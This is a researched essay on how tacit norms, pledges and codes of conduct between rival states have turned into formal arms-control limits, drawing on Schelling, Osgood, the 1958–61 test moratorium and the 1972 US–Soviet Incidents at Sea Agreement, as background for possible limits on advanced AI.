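# Tacit norms and informal codes of conduct as precursors to formal limits on AI

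## What is a tacit norm, and how does it differ from a code of conduct or a treaty?

Rival states sometimes refrain from actions that they could take and that no treaty forbids. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, although they had no formal agreement to do so. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre cite both cases as tacit understandings. They treat these as a form of arms control, which covers the limits that states place on developing, building or using weapons. Some limits of this kind began as habits and later became written rules, while in other cases governments wrote the rule first and the habit followed.

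A tacit norm is an unwritten limit that states observe and expect others to observe. States sustain it through forbearance, which means not doing something they could do because they expect their rivals to hold back too. A government that does not build a weapon because it cannot afford it is therefore not forbearing. Lamberth and Scharre list Germany's recall of its sawback bayonet in the First World War as a tacit understanding, but the case fits badly. Germany withdrew the blade after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it, so it was presumably protecting its own men rather than exchanging restraint with its enemies.

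### Six forms of limit

A limit between rivals can take at least six forms, which run below from the least formal to the most.

| Form | What a state promises, and to whom | Who can check | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit norm | Nothing in words; rivals infer the limit from conduct | Any state that can observe the conduct | The rival's restraint; no breach of law unless the norm has become custom |
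| Informal understanding | A limit conveyed orally or in notes, to the other party | The parties, with their own intelligence | The rival's restraint and its trust, usually out of public view |
| Unilateral pledge | Its own conduct, to named states or to the whole world | Anyone with the means, but with no right of access | Public embarrassment; sometimes a breach of law |
| Code of conduct | A written list of expected behaviour, to the other participants | The participants, usually with their own means | Protest and loss of standing, but no legal liability as such |
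| Treaty signed but not ratified | Not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending | Usually other states' own means, since inspections tend to wait for entry into force | An announcement that it will not ratify |
| Treaty in force with inspection | Defined obligations, to every other party | Inspectors, as well as other states' own means | Formal notice and a waiting period; a breach before then is unlawful |

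With a tacit norm, each side has to infer the limit from what the other does. Theories of tacit bargaining, in which actions and signals replace negotiation, try to explain how they do this. But two states can hold back for years with different ideas of where the limit is, and neither will find out until one crosses what the other considers the limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, therefore treats clarity about the expected restraint as essential to success, and describes restraint by tacit agreement alone as rare.

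An informal understanding removes some of that doubt because the parties have told each other what the limit is, though without a binding text and often in secret. A private assurance can still bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, assured Denmark that Norway would make no difficulties over Danish claims to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to his word. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, noted that lawyers still disagree about whether Ihlen's assurance was a unilateral act.

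Public pledges divide in a similar way. Most are political commitments, meaning promises with no legal force. A moratorium, a declared halt that a government can usually reverse, tends to be one of these. But some pledges do bind. Under the Commission's 2006 principles, a state's declaration can create a legal obligation if it is public, clear and specific, and shows a will to be bound. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister has the authority to make one, in speech or in writing, and if its scope is in doubt, it should be read narrowly. The state cannot then revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

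The Commission drew these principles largely from a dispute over French nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over the tests, and in 1974 French leaders announced that the tests would end. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, found that the announcements bound France even though no other state had promised anything in return.

A code of conduct differs from a pledge in having several participants and an agreed text. It lacks legal force because the participants did not intend to be legally bound. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), presented in June 2026 on behalf of a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, provisionally defines such an agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that does not, as such, create rights or obligations under international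 law. A document titled "memorandum of understanding" may still be a treaty, so lawyers have to examine each one. The committee considers a clause declaring the text non-binding "normally sufficient" evidence of intention, but other provisions may contradict it. For instance, a clause on settling disputes may suggest that the text does create obligations. The committee planned to consider at a later session which other signs of intention should count.

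A state that signs a treaty does not formally consent to be bound by it until it ratifies. Before then, it has few obligations. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

A treaty in force is harder to leave. A party to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have led it to withdraw. Inspectors check compliance with this treaty and with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a binding treaty can have no inspectors. To check compliance with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites, sensors and other remote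 instruments, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. So a tacit norm about visible activity can be easier to check than a treaty about something that happens indoors. Governments have a reason to avoid inspection even when they want the limit. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to reassure a rival may also show it where to attack.

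### Does the form matter?

Lamberth and Scharre think that legal status has little effect on whether a limit lasts. States broke binding treaties on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement restricting certain missile exports, has had some success. They think states comply because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. They base much of this argument on the political scientist James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that a breach by one side almost always led to breaches by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare.

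The evidence on tacit norms is good for wartime conduct and weaker beyond it. Morrow studied armies already fighting, which could see a violation and retaliate within days. A rival would find it much harder to see violations of a peacetime limit on what laboratories develop. The list of successful tacit norms probably also makes them look more effective than they are, since an unwritten limit that failed early may have left no record that anyone followed it.

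Morrow also found that treaties help states coordinate on what to restrain, and that democracies are somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent has broken the rules. A written treaty therefore helps even if states comply mostly out of fear. It can also do harm by leaving a loophole. The ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so when Germany released chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres, the wording technically allowed it. A strong enough general revulsion against gas would have ruled out both methods.

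### When practice becomes law

An unwritten limit can bind states legally if it becomes customary international law. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) give the standard test. There must be a general practice among states, and states must accept that practice as law, an acceptance lawyers call *opinio juris*. Without it, even a widespread practice is only usage. The UN General Assembly took note of these conclusions in *Identification of customary international law* (2019).

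For a practice to be general, enough states must follow it consistently, and they must be representative. They should include the states that the rule particularly affects. For a rule about navigation, for example, these are the coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. No fixed period has to pass, though the Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom". Restraint can count as practice, but only if it is deliberate. A state that has never had the means or the occasion to shoot down a satellite contributes little to a rule against doing so. Other states must also know of the practice, so a secret understanding may last for decades without moving any closer to customary law.

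Acceptance as law is the harder part to prove. States must follow the practice because they believe the law requires or permits it, not only because it is convenient or polite. Governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, for example, but none of them believes the law requires it. Habit alone does not make custom, because a state that considers itself free to stop has not accepted a rule. Acceptance is even harder to prove for prohibitions, because the evidence is mostly inaction, and a state may have many reasons for doing nothing.

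Lawyers look for evidence of a legal rule in what governments say and how they react to other states. The clearest sign is a public statement that the law forbids an act. A statement that no such rule exists can negate the evidence from years of compliance. Restraint that goes against a state's clear interests, or requires a large sacrifice, is better evidence than restraint that suits it. Even a breach can support the rule if the offender denies the act or claims an exception instead of disputing that the rule exists.

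The International Court of Justice applied the test to restraint in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). Some states argued that non-use since 1945 had become a legal prohibition. Others replied that the circumstances that might justify use had not arisen, and pointed to their policy of deterrence, which depends on a readiness to use the weapons. The judges found governments "profoundly divided" on the point and could not identify any acceptance as law. By eleven votes to three, they concluded that neither custom nor treaty contained a comprehensive ban. Fifty years of non-use had not created a customary ban, because the states whose conduct mattered most kept denying that the law required them to refrain.

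Custom can form among a limited number of states, including rivals, as long as they accept the practice as law among themselves. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming can stay outside it, unless the rule is among the most fundamental in international law.

The Commission recognises that a treaty may record an existing customary rule, settle one that was still emerging, or give rise to a practice that later becomes law for states outside the treaty as well. It also observes that a state which follows a treaty provision that does not bind it may be showing that it accepts the provision as law, unless it gives another explanation.

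### How one limit moved

The promise by nuclear-armed states not to use nuclear weapons against states without them has existed in several of these forms, as the International Court of Justice (1996) recorded. In April 1995 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states made the promise to the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in separate public statements. All but China made an exception for an attack by such a member in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. In March 1996 France, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a protocol to the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific. The protocol contained a similar promise in treaty language, and France declared that its commitment there amounted to the assurance it had already given. This is codification, in which states write an existing practice or understanding into an agreed text. The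 three states had not yet ratified the protocol when the Court gave its opinion that July.

Latin American states concluded the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967, long before the general pledge of 1995, and all five nuclear-weapon states ratified its protocol against using nuclear weapons on its members. Countries outside such nuclear-weapon-free zones largely had only the pledge. Non-nuclear states disputed whether the 1995 statements were legally binding, and the International Law Commission, which reviewed them in 2006, thought the wording justified their doubts.

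Other limits have skipped steps or been reversed. States adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026). It did not build on an existing customary ban, and no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was in force for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

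Which of these changes, from habit to written rule or from written rule to habit, have rival states made in the past, and why did some of them fail? What would have to be true for a limit on artificial intelligence (AI) to change in the same way?

Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which can write software, carry out research tasks and work for long periods with little supervision. Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical, means AI far beyond human ability in most intellectual work. Neither term has a precise boundary. Lamberth and Scharre point out that "No AI" would be less clear than a rule against all use of gas, because states could disagree about whether a given technology was AI. Rivals who wanted a limit they could recognise without a written agreement would probably need to base it on a particular act, such as sabotaging another state's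 AI project, rather than on the technology as a whole.

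## How can rivals settle on a limit without negotiating it?

Rivals who cannot or will not negotiate may still reach a limit if each can work out what the other will accept. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how this process, which he called tacit bargaining, works. He began with an easier problem, in which a couple who want to find each other get separated in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The wife will go wherever she thinks her husband will look, so he gains nothing by guessing which spot she likes best. They need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

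Thomas Schelling gave a few dozen people puzzles in which they had to coordinate without communicating. When he promised a prize to those who matched each other on heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York with nothing arranged, most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon.

Rivals differ from the lost couple because they prefer different outcomes. To model this, Schelling asked people to play the commanders of two opposing forces on a map. Each wanted as much land as possible while avoiding a clash, and had to draw a boundary without consulting the other. Most people on each side drew it along the river, and the 15 who did not drew 14 different lines. Players who stood to do worse from the obvious choice often made it anyway, because the two sides could not expect to agree on any other.

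A focal point has to be unique as well as conspicuous. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, and the four who chose crossroads all went to different ones. Extra information can also spoil a focal point. Players with incomes of $100 and $150 who had to share a $25 tax mostly split it in proportion to income, but when Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most split it equally.

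These were small samples, which he called unscientific, and the players had every reason to want a match, unlike a government that would rather have no limit. The experiments show how rivals could settle on a limit once both want one.

### Why limits of kind work better than limits of degree

Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives. His main example is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use against each other in Europe. "No gas" needs no explanation, but "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. Allowing gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might have been fairer. But a government guessing at its enemy's rule had no reason to pick one of these rules over another, and a wrong first guess could have ended all restraint. Schelling also listed a limit based on how the gas is delivered, which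 resembles the rule that states wrote before the First World War and Germany sidestepped at Ypres.

In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River, the border with China, and it used no atomic weapons. Schelling thought that a limit on the size of atomic weapons, or on their targets, would have been much harder to keep.

The gas case was not purely tacit, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned chemical weapons in war. Schelling took up this objection in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts. He argued that the protocol gave both sides a rule they could choose to follow, but that they followed it because they feared retaliation. He explained compliance with the wartime conventions on prisoners and hospitals the same way, since some of the governments that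 complied had shown few moral scruples elsewhere. An existing text can therefore serve as a focal point for restraint, even for a state that never signed it.

A focal point is obvious to both sides, but nobody designs it to be fair, so it may favour one of them. The side it hurts then has a reason to make it less clear, and Schelling noted that a bargainer can do so by introducing more definitions of every term.

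### How conduct carries a message

Rivals that do not negotiate have to make their proposals through their actions. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) gives examples from the Cold War. American bombers on patrol kept to one side of certain lines, which Soviet observers could presumably recognise and partly monitor. Neither side jammed the other's military communications. A state can make an offer by starting or stopping an activity and keeping to that change only as long as its rival does something comparable. A state can send a message by not acting only if its rival can see the restraint and knows that the state could have acted.

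Rivals can also communicate through how they retaliate. Schelling observed that governments tend to respond in kind. If Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington would first think of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries. The similarity shows the offender which act provoked the response and roughly where retaliation will stop.

Governments also use words, though often not addressed to each other. In another passage of *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's *Don't speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026), Schelling advised speaking to a serious audience and letting the adversary overhear. After Western experts discussed a Soviet book on strategy in great detail, its second edition softened some of the more extreme claims.

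Even a clear offer can fail to produce a limit. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, learned that Germany planned to buy about a quarter more battleships than he had expected. The Cabinet sent a minister to Berlin to say that Britain would keep to its own building plan if Germany kept to its original one, but would otherwise build two extra ships for each extra German one. Germany's leaders understood the offer but went ahead because they preferred to build.

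Rivals can also misread each other's restraint. Schelling imagined the United States moving its missiles to submarines, which are hard to destroy and so need not fire first in a crisis. The United States might hope that the Soviet Union would do the same, but Soviet planners might see only more American missiles. He argued that written agreements can survive some confusion about motives because the parties can point to the wording. An informal limit has no wording, so each side needs to understand what the other is trying to do.

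### When restraint pays

A limit that both sides recognise will still fail if either does better by breaking it. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to hold back or cheat. The political scientist James Fearon notes that modellers have commonly used a repeated version to represent arms races, with lasting cooperation representing an arms control agreement. In an older model, which Lewis Richardson devised in 1919, each state builds weapons at a rate that depends on its rival's stock, and neither makes any choices.

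The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the first state's payoff listed first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that cheats while its rival holds back gets a payoff T (here 5). If both hold back, each gets R (3), and if both cheat, each gets P (1). If the states play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1, though both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint.

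Repetition can change this. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. It depends on the state's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If the rivalry has a 10% chance of ending after each round, d cannot be above 0.9, however patient the state is.

Suppose that each state holds back until the other cheats, and after that always cheats. A state that keeps to the limit receives R in every round:

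R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

A state that cheats receives T once and P ever after:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d(T − P), and therefore:

**d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With the payoffs in the table, d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At 0.5, restraint and cheating are each worth 6. At 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating 14, while at 0.2, restraint is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. The minimum rises as the payoff from cheating grows. If T were 11 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.8.

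Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Many limits could satisfy the condition in the same rivalry, and the formula does not determine which one the states will settle on. Focal points therefore matter even when restraint would benefit both states.

In 1960, Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because future agreements are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. Where two parties expect no future agreements, he suggested dividing a single exchange into many small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep the money. If they pay in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time.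 A known final instalment still leaves a small temptation to cheat.

### Misread signals

The calculation assumes that each state sees correctly what the other has done, but rivals often do not. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 2011, originally 1985) compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to slow an arms race, and identifies four sources of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, problems of interpretation, and governments' imperfect control over their own organisations.

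The American fear of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s arose partly because Soviet leaders had encouraged, or at least not corrected, an exaggerated view of their missile force, and American intelligence could not disprove it. The United States built more missiles as a result. Rivals can also misread each other when both see the weapons clearly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) cites Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, who blamed the First World War partly on how each side had interpreted the other's arms purchases.

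Downs and Rocke returned to tacit bargaining in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), which Fearon lists among the works that use the repeated game. In that game, the best reply to an apparent breach is the mildest one that still makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that d is 0.9 and that a state answers cheating with a fixed number of rounds of mutual cheating, then returns to restraint. The cheater loses 1.8 points in one round of punishment, less than the 2 points it gained. Over two rounds it loses 3.4, which is enough to deter it. Permanent punishment would also deter it, but if the breach never happened, each side would needlessly lose 18 points instead of 3.4.

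Copying the rival's last move is not safe either. If both states do this and one wrongly believes that the other has cheated, they will take turns retaliating until one of them chooses not to respond.

### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted to use this habit of copying to reduce tension. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), he told a student audience that October that each hostile move in the Cold War produced a hostile reply, which confirmed each side's worst image of the other. But if the two sides copied hostile moves, they might copy friendly ones too. Earlier that year the Soviet Union had released the airmen of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy had repeated that American U-2 spy flights over Soviet territory had stopped. Osgood thought newspapers in both countries then described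 the other side noticeably differently.

He called his scheme Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes how it works. One side announces a new, peaceful policy and takes a step by itself, large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites the rival to take a step too, without specifying which, because a suspicious rival would probably think any specific demand excessive. If the rival does nothing, the initiator takes further small steps anyway. If the rival takes a step too, the initiator's next one can be somewhat larger. The initiator answers a hostile move firmly enough to show that it is not weak, but mildly enough that the process can continue.

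In the repeated game, a state that expects its rival to cheat will never start holding back. In Osgood's scheme, the initiator accepts a few bad rounds at low stakes to change that expectation. The scheme doesn't protect the initiator from a rival that accepts each concession and gives nothing back, so the steps have to stay small.

A government can follow both Osgood's advice to take small steps and Schelling's advice to avoid limits of degree, though the two seem to conflict. It can choose a step that gives up little but has a sharp boundary, such as stopping one kind of activity altogether instead of doing 10% less of everything.

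### The moratorium of 1958–61

The halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 is a test case for both theories. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) recounts that on 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union declared it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. All three tested heavily over the next seven months, then stopped while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. The halt lasted nearly three years.

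The halt in nuclear testing at first rested on public declarations. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. The Soviet government had said that it would not test unless the West did. From then on, the halt depended mostly on what each side expected the other to do. Writing in 1960, Schelling called the moratorium "a genuine instance of 'arms control'", although nobody had signed anything and neither side could inspect the other. Each side went without the technical benefits of testing, and each would probably have resumed if the other had. He thought a total halt was more stable than a partial one, because two governments deciding separately which sizes and altitudes of test to avoid would be unlikely to choose the same ones.

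The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and exploded dozens of devices that autumn. A series that large takes months to prepare, so preparations had almost certainly begun during the moratorium. The moratorium covered explosions, which other states could usually detect, but not preparations for them. A side that prepared in secret could expect a lead when it resumed testing, which increased the incentive to cheat. The Soviet government also pointed to France, which had taken no part in the moratorium and had tested its first bomb in 1960.

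McDonnell also blames doubts about whether anyone could verify a treaty, pressure in both countries to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public. Verification had become harder during the talks because scientists worked out, between two of the conferences, that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could muffle the shock.

McDonnell compares the moratorium with two other attempts at cooperation. Eisenhower's Open Skies plan of July 1955, which would have let each side fly over the other's territory, failed within two weeks. An understanding of 1964–66 about nuclear weapons in NATO succeeded and cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He concludes that cooperation lasts when neither side fears a relative loss, when leaders look far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. These conditions correspond roughly to a small T, a high d, and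 a rival that notices cheating promptly. His three cases, chosen partly for their different outcomes, can illustrate these conditions but not prove them.

### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Bunn describes this as a general halt to nuclear testing, but American tests continued underground. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book on the scheme, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and the speech matched it closely. In the speech, Kennedy announced a new policy and took a step that gave up little and had a clear boundary.

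The Soviet government responded quickly. It stopped jamming foreign radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the full text. The Soviet Union held no nuclear tests that year. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Over the following months both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons. They consulted informally before these announcements but did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

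Bunn credits Kennedy's initiative with bringing about the treaty, though he was writing to persuade President Biden to try something similar. The order of events counts against a simple version of his account. In the speech that contained the pledge, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to high-level talks on a test ban in Moscow, so the pledge cannot explain that decision. The pledge also required little new restraint, because neither country had tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1962, when both had finished long series of tests.

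Both governments had other strong motives for limiting tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them, and the public was angry that fallout from testing was turning up in milk. Both governments wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and Moscow was particularly worried about West Germany. Moscow's alliance with China was also breaking down. A treaty that left out underground tests avoided the quarrel over inspections, because each side could detect the other's tests anywhere else from a distance.

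In August 1962 the Soviet Union refused an American and British offer of a test ban that left out underground tests. Khrushchev accepted the idea on 2 July 1963, three weeks after Kennedy's speech, although the terms had hardly changed. The timing fits Kennedy's pledge, but it also fits the Cuban crisis and the break with China. The pledge probably helped Khrushchev settle quickly and defend the settlement at home. There is less reason to think it created his interest in a ban.

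No treaty required the later cuts, but they are still weak evidence for Osgood because they too involved little sacrifice. The United States, for example, was already making more nuclear material than it needed. By the autumn of 1963 the exchange was slowing down, partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching. Bunn's other example is from 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad without a treaty, and the Soviet Union and then Russia made similar cuts. These cuts were much larger, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and had its own reasons to bring its weapons home.

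Restraint on atmospheric testing preceded the text of the 1963 treaty by only about seven months, and an earlier, longer halt had failed. The treaty did not cover underground testing, which the nuclear powers continued for decades. They did not agree on a text banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.

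## How did the US and Soviet navies get from collisions to an agreed rule book in 1972?

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other on the open sea. Ships deliberately bumped each other, which sailors call shouldering, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks or made mock attacks. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules against such conduct and remains in place between the United States and Russia.

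The confrontation had begun in the air. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a study for the US National Defense University, trace the early incidents to American spy flights along and sometimes across the Soviet border. By one account, more than 200 American airmen were lost between 1945 and 1960. In the 1960s the Soviet navy, until then mostly a coastal force, sent growing numbers of warships and intelligence vessels into the open ocean, and most of the dangerous encounters then took place at sea.

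### Collisions, a lull and an invitation

On 10 May 1967 a Soviet warship collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan, and another hit it the next day. Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy captain who teaches international law, writes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that the Walker had been trying to stop Soviet ships from disrupting flights from the aircraft carrier Hornet.

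The collisions caused only dents and broken guardrails, and Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks they were probably accidents. The political reaction was more alarming. Gerald Ford, then House Republican leader, suggested that future orders to American captains include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet navy's commander, replied that it was easy to imagine the result if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

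The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet government at first declined. That May, a Soviet bomber making close passes over the carrier Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Incidents at sea fell markedly late that year and stayed low through 1969, which Redden and Saunders attribute partly to American complaints. In 1970 the Soviet navy held Okean 70, an exercise involving more than 200 ships, and harassment increased on both sides.

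The lull was the closest the two navies came to a tacit norm. Neither had told the other exactly what it would refrain from doing, so captains had no shared rule to follow when the fleets met again in large numbers. In November 1970, the Soviet government surprised the Americans by accepting the invitation.

Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason. Earlier air incidents had usually involved a few aircraft closely directed by ground controllers, but a clash between ships could draw in others nearby before anyone in Moscow or Washington could intervene. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the talks that his navy's leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or skill to sail so close to the Americans.

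By then the two sides were spying on each other in much the same way, so both had vulnerable ships and aircraft to protect. Relations between the two governments were also improving. The historian David Winkler, whose work Redden and Saunders draw on, adds that the Soviet Union had a large merchant fleet that its navy could not protect everywhere. An agreement would also raise the Soviet navy's standing at home, because no other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart.

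The negotiators met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. During the first round, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow the following spring. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, took this to mean they would get a deal, because leaders like to have something to sign at a summit. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

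### What the rules require

The agreement took effect at once. It binds both states, although the US Senate did not have to approve it and neither side has inspectors. It first requires captains to follow the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions. Ships operating near each other must stay well clear, and those near a formation must not hinder its movements. Formations must not manoeuvre in recognised shipping lanes. Captains must stay well away from any ship that is launching or recovering aircraft or taking on supplies, since it cannot easily change course.

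A ship spying on another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and must not endanger it or get in its way when manoeuvring. Ships in sight of each other must use agreed signals to announce what they are doing, and must also signal when exercising with submerged submarines.

Other rules bar ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other. Ships may not launch objects towards passing ships or shine searchlights on their bridges, where the light might blind the crew while they steer. Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution, and may not simulate attacks on them, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects nearby. Each government must give warning, usually three to five days ahead, of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft.

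A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. The following year the navies adopted a special code of signals. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), "UY2" means that a ship is about to conduct missile exercises, and "ZL3" that it has received a signal but not understood it.

Soviet negotiators wanted to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The US Navy refused, insisting that conduct should follow the general rules of seamanship. The Soviet side gave way in return for a promise that the two could revisit the question, according to the historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. Fixed distances would presumably have kept American patrols further from the ships they were watching, and captains in 1972 had no satellite navigation to measure distances precisely. Moss thinks better instruments have since strengthened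 the case for fixed distances.

The agreement also leaves out submerged submarines. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the lack of rules for encounters between submarines to American insistence. The motive was probably secrecy, because a navy that secretly follows enemy submarines is unlikely to want to discuss how close it gets.

Schelling's argument for limits of kind rather than degree helps explain which rules have caused trouble. A captain can easily tell whether he is aiming a gun at another ship, but whether he is staying "well clear" of it is a matter of degree. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, complained that the agreement still did not specify how close was too close.

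### A yearly meeting between navies

The agreement requires the two sides to exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies and to meet every year to review how it is working. Officers rather than diplomats run the process, and the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) counts this among the reasons for its success.

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) instructs American commanders on how to report suspected violations. The ship or aircraft promptly reports the incident by message, and naval headquarters can raise it with the Russian attaché soon afterwards. These exchanges do not count as diplomatic protests. Within 15 working days the commander sends a written report with a chronology, a chart of both sides' movements and, ideally, video that also shows part of his own ship.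 The navy also wants reports on alleged American violations, because the annual meeting discusses both.

This procedure reduces the risk of misread signals because a navy that can ask about an incident before it responds has a chance to tell one pilot's mistake from a policy. In another article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler reports that an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. Secrecy made such an admission easier, and Winkler notes that American officers had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers they meant to discuss.

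The agreement's review meetings continued when other military contacts stopped. In the spring of 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet forces harassed the USS Harlan County while it observed their exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans alleged six violations in eight days, then two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, but a Defense Department lawyer argued that the Soviet Union could call this a breach, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The delegation went to Moscow in May but turned down lavish entertainment outside the capital. The Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Winkler, in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, cites this episode as evidence of the agreement's value when relations were bad. In 1985 the Americans did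 postpone a review, from May to November, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

### Did the number of incidents fall?

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and doesn't define an incident or say who counted them. The starting figure may also reflect the surge after 1970, and incidents had already dropped once without an agreement, during the earlier lull.

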